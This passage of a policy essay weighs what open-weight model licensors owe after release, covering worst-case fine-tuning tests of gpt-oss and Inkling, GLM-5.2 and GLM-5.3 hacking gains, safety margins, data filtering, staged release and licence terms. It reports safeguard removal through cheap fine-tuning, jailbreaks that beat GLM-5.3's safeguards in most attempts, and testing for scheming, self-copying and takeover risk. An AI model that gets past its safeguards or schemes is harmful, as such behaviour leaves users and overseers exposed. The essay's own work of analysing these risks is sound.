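They don't say outright that a licensor must revise these documents after a discovery, but their proposed card has fields for the date of the last update, the next scheduled review, a safety contact and a process for reporting problems. These fields would be pointless if nobody maintained the card. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* goes further by asking licensors and hosting platforms to decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model or change its licence to limit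 further use. Williams and colleagues suggest that licensors warn downstream modifiers, where possible, if a modification seems to have increased the risk.

If Z.ai had followed this view in July 2026, it would have checked CAISI's result and added it to the GLM-5.2 model card, with the test date and conditions. It would then have told the inference providers and modifiers it could reach about the result, and considered whether the next version needed different terms. Saying nothing would count as a failure even if Z.ai could do nothing about copies already downloaded.

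One objection is that licence terms don't stop attackers, because the licensor usually can't see who breaks them and someone planning a crime is unlikely to be put off by a licence. Partnership on AI adds that restrictive terms may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which could leave the safest models with fewer users and less investment.

Chae and colleagues concede that enforcement is difficult but reply that it doesn't have to happen in court. They propose making people acknowledge safety information before they download a model, letting users report misuse, giving well-documented models more visibility, and having platforms remove models repeatedly linked to abuse. Most of these measures depend on the hosting platform, so licensors can't carry them out alone.

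The objection is also much stronger against new terms than against corrections. A business that runs GLM-5.2 as an agent has its own reasons to want to know that the model will help write exploits. It can then restrict the model's network access or switch to another model without the licensor enforcing anything. Corrections and warnings are therefore the best-supported parts of this view, and they also take the least effort.

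### Duties follow control

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups, held a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. The resulting report divides fifteen safety measures among licensors, modifiers, hosting platforms and application developers, on the principle that a duty is useful only if whoever has it can carry it out.

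The report illustrates this with sexual images made without the subject's consent. The licensor can screen the training data, and a modifier can add filters. The hosting platform can enforce its rules against models built to produce such images, and the application developer can detect the images and let users report them. Social media companies can limit their spread. If only the licensor had duties, most of these opportunities would go unused.

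This approach works well for discoveries that no licensor could have made alone, such as the pairing of DeepSeek v4 Pro with GLM-5.1. The person who combines two models knows what the pair can do and decides who can use it.

When someone announces a discovery, the licensor should pass on what it knows and act in any role it still has. A licensor that sells access to its model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, has the same duties as any other inference provider. Partnership on AI asks platforms that run models online to monitor use directly. Platforms can't monitor how people use downloaded models, so it asks them to act on reports of abuse and reduce the visibility of models modified for harm.

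Williams and colleagues consider what the law might require of modifiers, whom they define as anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model or builds scaffolding around it. They would impose duties on only a few of these people. The original model would already have to be subject to regulation, and the modifier would need to have either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, heavy use of computing power, and an explicit warning from the licensor.

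Modifiers who met these conditions would have to register with a regulator, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it. The proposal also bears on the licensor's duties after release, because publishing a clear warning makes it harder for a modifier to plead ignorance.

Control over an open-weight model is spread across many people and companies. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. Modifiers range from individuals to multinational companies, and they often know too little about how the original was built to judge the effects of their changes. Partnership on AI warns that with so many people involved, some responsibilities may be left to no one. Someone who runs a model at home for criminal purposes, with its safeguards removed, has complete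 control over it and no intention of meeting any duty.

The reply is that clear duties and better information can change what careless developers do. For deliberate misuse, Partnership on AI looks to public-safety measures such as biosecurity. Williams and colleagues also want rules for upstream developers first. They would regulate modifiers only if modified models caused enough harm despite those rules, and in March 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models. That could mean that such harm was rare, or that investigators rarely check whether the model involved had been modified.

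### Build defences and leave published models alone

The fourth view begins with marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The usual source for the argument is Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). People without a new release still have search engines, closed models, ordinary hacking tools and every open model published earlier, so a model that only repeats what these easily provide adds little risk. It can even reduce risk, because defenders use it too. Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that there was broad agreement on judging openness this way. Few measurements have followed, however, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with the alternatives.

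AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict one only when evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. The essay points out that a harmful answer from a model is only one step towards harm. Banks can block transactions, security companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the materials needed for weapons. It also objects that restrictions leave everyone dependent on the few companies that sell access to the best models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Qwen alone.

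In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people towards unmonitored channels. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules on chips and office software, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a licensor withdraws a model, since most users might switch to another one.

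Gomes argues more convincingly about closed models that keeping the weights private doesn't solve the problem if the company sells the ability to retrain them. Researchers removed the safeguards from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes also wants controls on open models. The paper proposes chips that keep verifiable records of large training runs, overseen by an international body, and acknowledges that chips already in use would escape such controls for years.

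A licensor that followed this view would keep the weights available after a discovery and help people defend themselves. For GLM-5.2, it would tell defenders what the model can do and encourage software maintainers to use it on their own code before attackers do. It would also compare the newly discovered ability with what other models could already do.

Judging models by marginal risk has a serious weakness when new ones appear every few weeks. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5% over the one before, the last would leave it 63% higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues raise this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

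Supporters of openness can accept such a review and still argue that defences improve over the same period. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for new diseases, because software companies can issue fixes within days, while defences against a new disease take far longer to build. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", but that claim is much harder to defend for hacking after the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026.

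*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. With 30 million deaths in such a pandemic, a 0.1% chance gives 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest presumably comes from the chance being above 0.1% and from the possibility of even worse outbreaks. The essay acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many competent people would try to make such weapons.

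Even so, the essay concludes that the benefits of release probably outweigh the deaths. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under human control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of AI taking over at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk would save more lives than the releases would take. The argument depends heavily on that number and on how much the research helps. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with small ones. If that is typical, licensors could provide most of the benefit by publishing small models, which become dangerous later than large ones.

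The essay doesn't endorse releasing such models and describes doing so as an aggressive step for a company to take alone. It also recommends that licensors filter virology out of the training data and campaign for better screening of DNA orders. The writer is willing to accept very serious harm for the sake of openness, but still thinks models should stay closed if they could substantially speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

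### Where the views fit together and where they part

A licensor could follow much of all four views at once by testing with a margin before release, keeping the model card up to date, passing discoveries to the people who can act on them and supporting defensive work. Tse and colleagues combine most of this in one framework. They treat hosting platforms as one of the main remaining points of control after release, and they allow more risk where society is better prepared. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for outside testing and a documented decision before release.

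The views conflict over particular choices, such as whether to release a model that comes close to a danger level in testing when nobody has shown that similar models cause harm. Supporters of a safety margin would hold the model back, while AI Frontiers would favor releasing it. Better evidence would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because supporters of a margin ask the licensor to show that release is safe enough, while AI Frontiers asks for evidence of danger before anyone restricts release.

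Views split in a similar way over how to respond to a serious discovery after release. Partnership on AI wants licensors to have criteria for ending hosting or changing the licence, but someone who thinks the marginal risk is small would see little benefit in either. The licensor's silence matters less when others know about the discovery. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2, so inference providers could act without hearing from Z.ai. If a researcher reports a flaw to the licensor in private, nobody else can respond until one of them discloses it.

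Six questions of fact and law decide much of the rest:

1. **Can testing before release find what others will find later?** If it usually can, a licensor can base its decision on a modest margin. If it often can't, much more depends on what people do after release.
2. **Can a licensor tighten a licence after publication?** If the old terms continue to cover existing copies, new ones will affect only later versions, and the licensor's continuing duties come down mainly to correcting and warning.
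3. **Can it correct the documentation, and will anyone read the correction?** A warning helps only if it reaches the people running copies and derivatives. Chae and colleagues found that popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so demand alone may not produce good documentation.
4. **How much can anyone see of a model once its weights are public?** Platforms and providers can act only on misuse that they can detect or that someone reports to them.
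5. **Whom does the law oblige to act?** Tse and colleagues regard it as unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes. Without a legal duty, each company can wait for another to move first.
6. **What can a response still achieve when a dangerous ability is already in circulation?** Withdrawing a model does little if equally capable ones remain available. Defensive work does more if defenders can use the new ability before attackers do, and the answer may differ between a software flaw and a virus.

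## Can testing before release find what others will find later?

To leave a sensible margin, a licensor has to know what a determined attacker could already do with its model and guess how much more people will be able to do with it over the next year or two. The usual safety tests help with neither. Wallace and colleagues point out that licensors had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, but a serious attacker would retrain the model first.

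### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI published Wallace and colleagues' worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. The company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The test covered biology and cyberattacks but not self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the policy's "High" danger level in that area. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

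The team took a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They rewarded it for answering requests it would normally refuse. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that carried solutions.

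The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison with o3 matters most because High is defined in words, without a score, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below it. If the retrained gpt-oss could do no more than o3, it was also below High.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the gpt-oss version OpenAI planned to release.

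The hacking results hardly changed. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four points. The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching open-source code offline, but probably not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

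According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI released the weights.

This reasoning is weak because nobody measured the gap between o3 and High. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was roughly level with o3, and OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The High threshold may therefore have been only a little above what the test found. However, the team didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which made the comparison more cautious because it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

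### A narrower test of Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it tested them. It ran its own safety tests and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. Those versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

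OpenAI removed its model's refusals and then trained it to be more skilled, whereas Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals. The Thinking Machines test could reveal capabilities that Inkling's refusals had hidden, but not those it might gain from a few weeks of further training. The company also gives no scores, so if someone later finds greater capabilities in Inkling, nobody will be able to tell how far off the original estimate was.

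The result may not hold for the company's next model either. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Thinking Machines expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

No one has published a count of how many open-weight releases report a test of this kind, but gpt-oss and Inkling are the clear examples. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues with contributors from 13 countries, lists such testing as a research priority. Experts would have little reason to list an established routine as a research priority, so the practice is probably still rare.

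### Why the results go out of date

A team with better data or a newer method can still beat the result a licensor gets from tests with tampering, so Tse and colleagues are too generous when they write that such tests give "tighter upper bounds" on what a model can do at worst. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

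Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several methods they didn't try, including scaffolds that divide work among several agents, specialised security software, combinations with other models, and larger and more varied training sets. They also report that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. A good harness that tracks progress and sends the model back to unfinished leads could partly fix these weaknesses without any change to the weights.

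Most of the techniques in the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because licensors do much of this work themselves before release.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by giving GLM-5.2's base model more post-training, provides a newer measurement. The two launches were 59 days apart. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives Z.ai's own scores for both models:

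| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours per task | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours per task | 39 solved | 130 solved |

The British and American government testers had independently measured GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 24%, so the starting point does not depend only on Z.ai's own report. The new scores are probably below the model's maximum. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model had one attempt at each of 869 ExploitGym tasks and that ExploitBench runs stopped after 300 rounds of interaction. When the ExploitGym time limit was extended from two hours to six, the model solved 24% more tasks.

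The gain depends heavily on the test. The same training added 7 points on CyberGym, where GLM-5.2 already scored well, and 30 points on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym it more than tripled the number of tasks solved. A licensor therefore needs to estimate later gains separately for each hacking ability it worries about, using a test on which the model still has room to improve.

Z.ai's model card says that these abilities developed faster than expected, especially those used in the later stages of an attack. According to Axios, the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks, so only the size of the gain can have surprised it. If a developer can misjudge the effect of its own training, predicting what others will achieve with the model after release will be even harder.

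Z.ai had far more data and computing power than most outsiders, so its gain shows only what a well-funded team could do with GLM-5.2. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss with a well-funded team in mind, but training the model on hacking tasks produced almost no improvement. A licensor that had used the gpt-oss result to set its allowance for GLM-5.2 would have set it far too low. The models, the tests and the amount of training all differed, so an allowance measured on one model is a poor guide to the next.

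### Working out a margin

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a licensor scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of some dangerous ability and decides that the danger level L is 60. After worst-case fine-tuning, its new model scores S = 42. The room left for later gains is

L − S = 60 − 42 = 18 points

The licensor also has records of ten similar models. For each one, it knows how far outsiders raised the score in the two years after release:

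3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 27 points

If the new model resembles the old ones, it has about a 20% chance of crossing the danger level, because two of the ten old models gained more than 18 points. The average gain of 12 points would raise its score only from 42 to 54, so the average alone makes the model look safe.

If the licensor will accept only a 10% chance, it needs a margin of 20 points, because nine of the ten models gained no more than that. The highest acceptable score is then 40, so a model that scores 42 fails. If the test result could also be off by 3 points, the limit falls to 37. A careful licensor thus needs a margin of 23 points, nearly double the average gain, to allow for both an unusually large gain and test error.

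Real licensors have neither the list of past gains nor a danger level expressed as a score. OpenAI had to use another model as its reference point. Without the list, a licensor has to guess how bad the worst cases might be, and people who disagree about releasing a model can choose different guesses.

### What a wide margin costs

In the invented example, eight out of ten models like this one would never have become dangerous. A licensor that holds back all ten loses eight useful releases to prevent two harmful ones. Users of those eight would have included companies that can't send private data to an outside provider and researchers who need to look inside a model. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few companies with closed models.

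A single licensor that withholds an ability may also achieve little, because another company may well release an open-weight model with that ability within the year. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model is 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how the harm compares with the benefit. Let B be the value of a harmless release and H the net harm of one that crosses the danger level. Holding back all ten models is better if

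2H > 8B, or H > 4B

A model that helped someone start a pandemic would do far more than four times as much harm as a typical release does good, so a wide margin is easy to defend in biology. The case is less clear for hacking, because defenders benefit from the same ability and can repair much of the damage. The calculation also assumes that holding a model back prevents the harm, but if a rival publishes an equivalent model four months later, the licensor has prevented only four months of harm.

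Supporters of margins would apply them only to models near the frontier. Withholding the weights of such a model rarely means shelving it, since the licensor can sell access through its own servers in the meantime. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today may become safe to release later, once defences have improved. These replies are convincing for the large majority of open-weight models, which are nowhere near a danger level, but less convincing for the few at the frontier, which are also the models users most want to download.

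### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A licensor can also try to reduce the later gains by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

The stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

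The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, and the models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt or retrieved by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of safeguard helped, but no defence they tested stopped attacks that combined retrieval with fine-tuning. Filtering can therefore reduce the gains from later fine-tuning but does little to limit those from better search tools. In the invented example, a filter that halved every later gain would cut the largest from 27 points to 13.5. The model that scored 42 would then have enough room, even allowing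 for an error of 3 points. If most of the gains came from search tools, the filter would hardly change the calculation.

The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. After they removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models performed about equally well in biology. One likely reason is that half a dataset still contains plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues note that such comparisons are difficult because model cards often don't state how much data the licensor removed.

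Filtering may also work less well on larger models. A model much more capable than those in *Deep Ignorance* might work out some of the missing material from ordinary science. The models in that study were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half the questions correctly on a four-option biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. Filtering looks most promising where the danger lies in specific facts, as it often does in biology.

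### Staged release and the case of GLM-5.3

A staged release lets outsiders start looking for unexpected abilities while the licensor still controls the model. Thinking Machines describes a sequence in which a small group first gets access through the company's servers, the public then gets monitored access, and the company may finally publish the weights. It recommends adding a stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The idea still fits the problem well, because outsiders can try many of the modifications they would make after release while the provider watches and can revoke their access.

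The clearest case so far is GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, until 28 August 2026, while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

Z.ai was right about the main point, that GLM-5.3 is skilled at security work, and announced it before anyone could download the model. With GLM-5.2, outsiders had reported this skill. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, the security research company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). These tests added detail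 to what Z.ai had disclosed, but neither revealed an entirely new kind of ability.

The safeguards held up much less well. A month after the weights came out, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but CAISI had already found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave out the screening and monitoring.

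Two weeks is also a short head start for defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues say those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later, and Fasano and colleagues regard it as similar to Mythos in its ability to build complete exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

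Z.ai set the length of the delay when it announced the model, before the partners had finished testing. The delay left time to strengthen the safeguards, but fixing its length in advance suggests that Z.ai expected to release the model whatever the testers found. A stage works as a test only if some result would stop the release. Thinking Machines says that each step should depend on the evidence, but it has not yet published its own conditions for stopping.

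Even a well-run staged release shows only what people can find with the methods and time available. Such a release would probably have revealed GLM-5.2's performance in a simple harness, which Semgrep measured within six days of release, but it could not have revealed how much a harness invented a year later would add to that performance.

### A record of forecasts

Nobody knows how often pre-release tests prove accurate, because licensors rarely publish predictions that later events could contradict. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, publishing scores, describing the attacker it had in mind and estimating how many attempts the hardest challenges would take. No known discovery has contradicted its conclusion, but that is only weak evidence that the conclusion was right, since few people have a reason to spend a large budget on a model from 2025 and report the result.

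A useful record would begin before release, with the licensor publishing its test for each dangerous ability, the model's best score after worst-case fine-tuning, and the scores it is 90% confident nobody will exceed within one year and within two. The licensor would also describe the attacker it assumed. Zhang proposes fixing such assumptions in advance, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial, and specifying the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

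Independent testers would repeat the test after one year and again after two, using the best harnesses and derivative models they could find. They would have to retest every model in the record, including those that had attracted no attention. Otherwise the record would have the same bias as the published discoveries, which come mostly from people whose tricks worked.

If the forecasts were sound, later results would exceed about one in ten of them. Twenty forecasts would be enough for a first judgement. Five or more of the twenty would fail only about 4% of the time if the forecasts were sound, but about 76% of the time if licensors were overconfident and each forecast had a 30% chance of failing. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a single new technique can raise the scores of many models at once, so the record would have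 to cover several years.

It would also show how the later gains vary between models. If most were small and similar in size, licensors could rely on a modest margin and publish with some confidence. If a few models gained far more than the rest, as in the invented example, no practical margin would cover every case, and what licensors and others do after release would matter more.

Researchers could start with gpt-oss, because its weights are public and the hacking challenges OpenAI used come from public competitions. A team with the harnesses and training methods of late 2026 could repeat the hacking half of the study and measure how much sixteen months of progress has added to the model's hacking ability.

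## Can a licence be tightened after publication?

When an outsider finds a capability that the licensor's tests missed, the licensor may want to forbid its use. It can set any terms it likes for the next version of the model. It can also put new terms on its own download page for the existing weights, but the same file usually remains available elsewhere under the old ones. It can change the terms for copies people already have only if the original licence allowed for changes, and no court appears to have ruled on whether such a clause is enforceable for model weights.

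How much room the licensor has depends on the kind of licence it chose at release:

| Licence | Copies already downloaded | New downloads of the same weights | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (Apache 2.0, MIT) | Old terms continue | New terms on the licensor's page, old terms on copies from elsewhere | Any terms |
| Fixed list of forbidden uses (CreativeML OpenRAIL-M) | Old list continues, and the licensor can't add to it | New list on the licensor's page, old list on copies from elsewhere | Any terms |
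| Use policy that the licensor can revise (Gemma) | Licensor can announce a new ban, but users may dispute that it binds them | New policy for people who accept it | Any terms |

### Permissive licences

The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, gives every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2, uses neither word, but it has no clause for ending the permission or adding conditions later. When CAISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, Z.ai had no way under the licence to forbid people who had already downloaded the model from using it for this.

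Z.ai could have put a stricter licence on its own download page. Anyone with an earlier copy could still have republished the weights under the MIT licence, and users who disliked the new terms would have used that copy instead. The *FAQ* of the RAIL Initiative, which promotes responsible-AI licences, warns that switching away from a permissive licence may lead some users to abandon the model or stay on an older version.

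Some licensors publish a use policy alongside a permissive licence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open models with weights under Apache 2.0. To download them from Hugging Face, a user must accept an acceptable use policy, and the site records the acceptance. The developers keep the policy in a separate repository, so they could revise it for later users without changing the licence. But Apache 2.0 lets anyone who has accepted the policy repost the weights without requiring others to accept it, so people who download that copy may never have agreed to the policy.

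OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss is also separate from the Apache licence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says the resulting freedom makes gpt-oss attractive to the US government, which can run it on isolated classified networks with "no usage policy to negotiate".

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that permissive licences make up over 60% of the licences listed for models on Hugging Face. A company's models don't always share a licence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists Apache 2.0 for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but a non-commercial research licence for a smaller one. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 incorporates an acceptable use policy. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Moonshot published Kimi K2 that July under an MIT licence with one extra condition requiring very large commercial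 services to display the model's name.

Licensors change terms between versions, sometimes to loosen them. Llama 2's licence barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) notes that Llama 3.1's licence dropped that ban and required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama".

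### Fixed lists of forbidden uses

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), one of the first open licences to restrict what people do with a model. Clause 2 grants an irrevocable copyright licence, subject to the other terms. Clause 5 forbids eleven uses listed in an attachment, such as exploiting minors, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

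The list doesn't mention hacking or weapons, but it forbids any use that breaks the law, so an illegal attack on a company's network would breach the licence even if nobody had foreseen that the model could help with one. The list may not cover a dangerous use that is lawful, as publishing a working exploit for an unfixed flaw is in many places. The licensor can't add such a use later.

Clause 4 requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to impose at least the same restrictions, and allows them to add others to their own modified version. Someone who modifies the model and discovers a new danger can therefore tighten the terms of their own version, but the original model stays under the original restrictions.

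Although the grant is irrevocable, clause 7 lets the licensor restrict use "remotely or otherwise", update the model electronically, and alter its output through updates. But the right to restrict covers only use that already violates the licence, so it doesn't apply to users who have complied. Remote updates also require a connection to the user's copy, which a weights file on the user's own disk doesn't have.

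One sentence of clause 7 could have affected law-abiding users, and it was the nearest thing to a product recall in an open model licence. It required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". If a licensor had discovered a serious fault and published a repaired version, everyone with an old copy would have had to try to switch.

### Why licensors dropped the duty to update

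The duty to update came from BigScience, an international research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM and wrote a licence for it in 2022. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience intended the duty for exceptional cases in which a critical failure of a model could lead to unforeseen harm. Users would then have to move to a version that fixed the failure.

But the wording didn't mention exceptional cases. Some users pointed out that it could oblige them to adopt every new version at their own expense, even a worse one. A later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, removed the sentence, and the people drafting a licence for code-writing models planned to do the same.

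Google put a nearly identical duty into its first terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, in February 2024. Willison (2024) disliked it because running your own model protects you from updates that break carefully tested prompts. Google had removed the duty by March 2025, and its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025) keep only the statement that Google may update Gemma from time to time. Even this loosening didn't reach every copy, as the download page for Ollama's *gemma:7b* still carries the terms dated 21 February 2024.

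The users' objection was sound, but a narrower clause would have met it. A licensor could limit the duty to versions it has publicly recalled for a stated fault, and give users a fixed period to switch. This would work for a fault that harms the person running the model, like the attempted upload that Cohere reported in Qwen3.8, since most users would want the repair anyway. It would do little about a newly discovered hacking ability, because an attacker who wanted that ability would keep the old version.

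### Policies that the licensor can revise

The Gemma terms leave the most room for tightening. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), last modified on 1 April 2026, forbid the uses listed in a separate policy and make that policy part of the agreement. That policy, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), opens with a statement that Google may update it from time to time. If Google added a ban on exploit development, it could argue that the ban applied to every existing copy of the models these terms cover. It could then terminate the agreement with anyone who broke the ban, who would have to delete all their copies and derivatives.

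Users could counter that the policy was fixed on the day they first accepted it, because one clause refers to what the parties have agreed "as of the date of acceptance". Google could reply that its terms treat use of the model as acceptance, so anyone who keeps using Gemma accepts the current policy. The terms contain no procedure for telling users about a change. People who redistribute Gemma must supply a copy of the terms and a notice of where to find them online, so a recipient's copy may differ from the version on Google's website.

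A licensor has less need to revise a policy that was broad from the start. Google's 2024 policy already forbade using Gemma to generate malware or help people commit crimes. But it also forbade attempts to bypass safety filters or make the model violate the policy, which researchers looking for hidden abilities often have to do. Henderson and Lemley describe how Midjourney, which sells access to a closed image model, removed a threatening clause about copyright after researchers said it deterred their work. A licensor that tightens its terms should exempt good-faith testing, or it may discourage people from finding and reporting the next problem.

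The April 2026 terms don't apply to Gemma 4, which has its own licence. A reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that Google's service terms and use policy govern access through its servers. Google can enforce a new rule on people who run Gemma 4 there by closing their accounts, even if the licence for the downloaded weights allows what the rule forbids.

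### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A copyright licence gives permission to do something that the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, users don't need permission to copy them, and the licence's conditions become much harder to enforce. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think this is probably the case in the United States.

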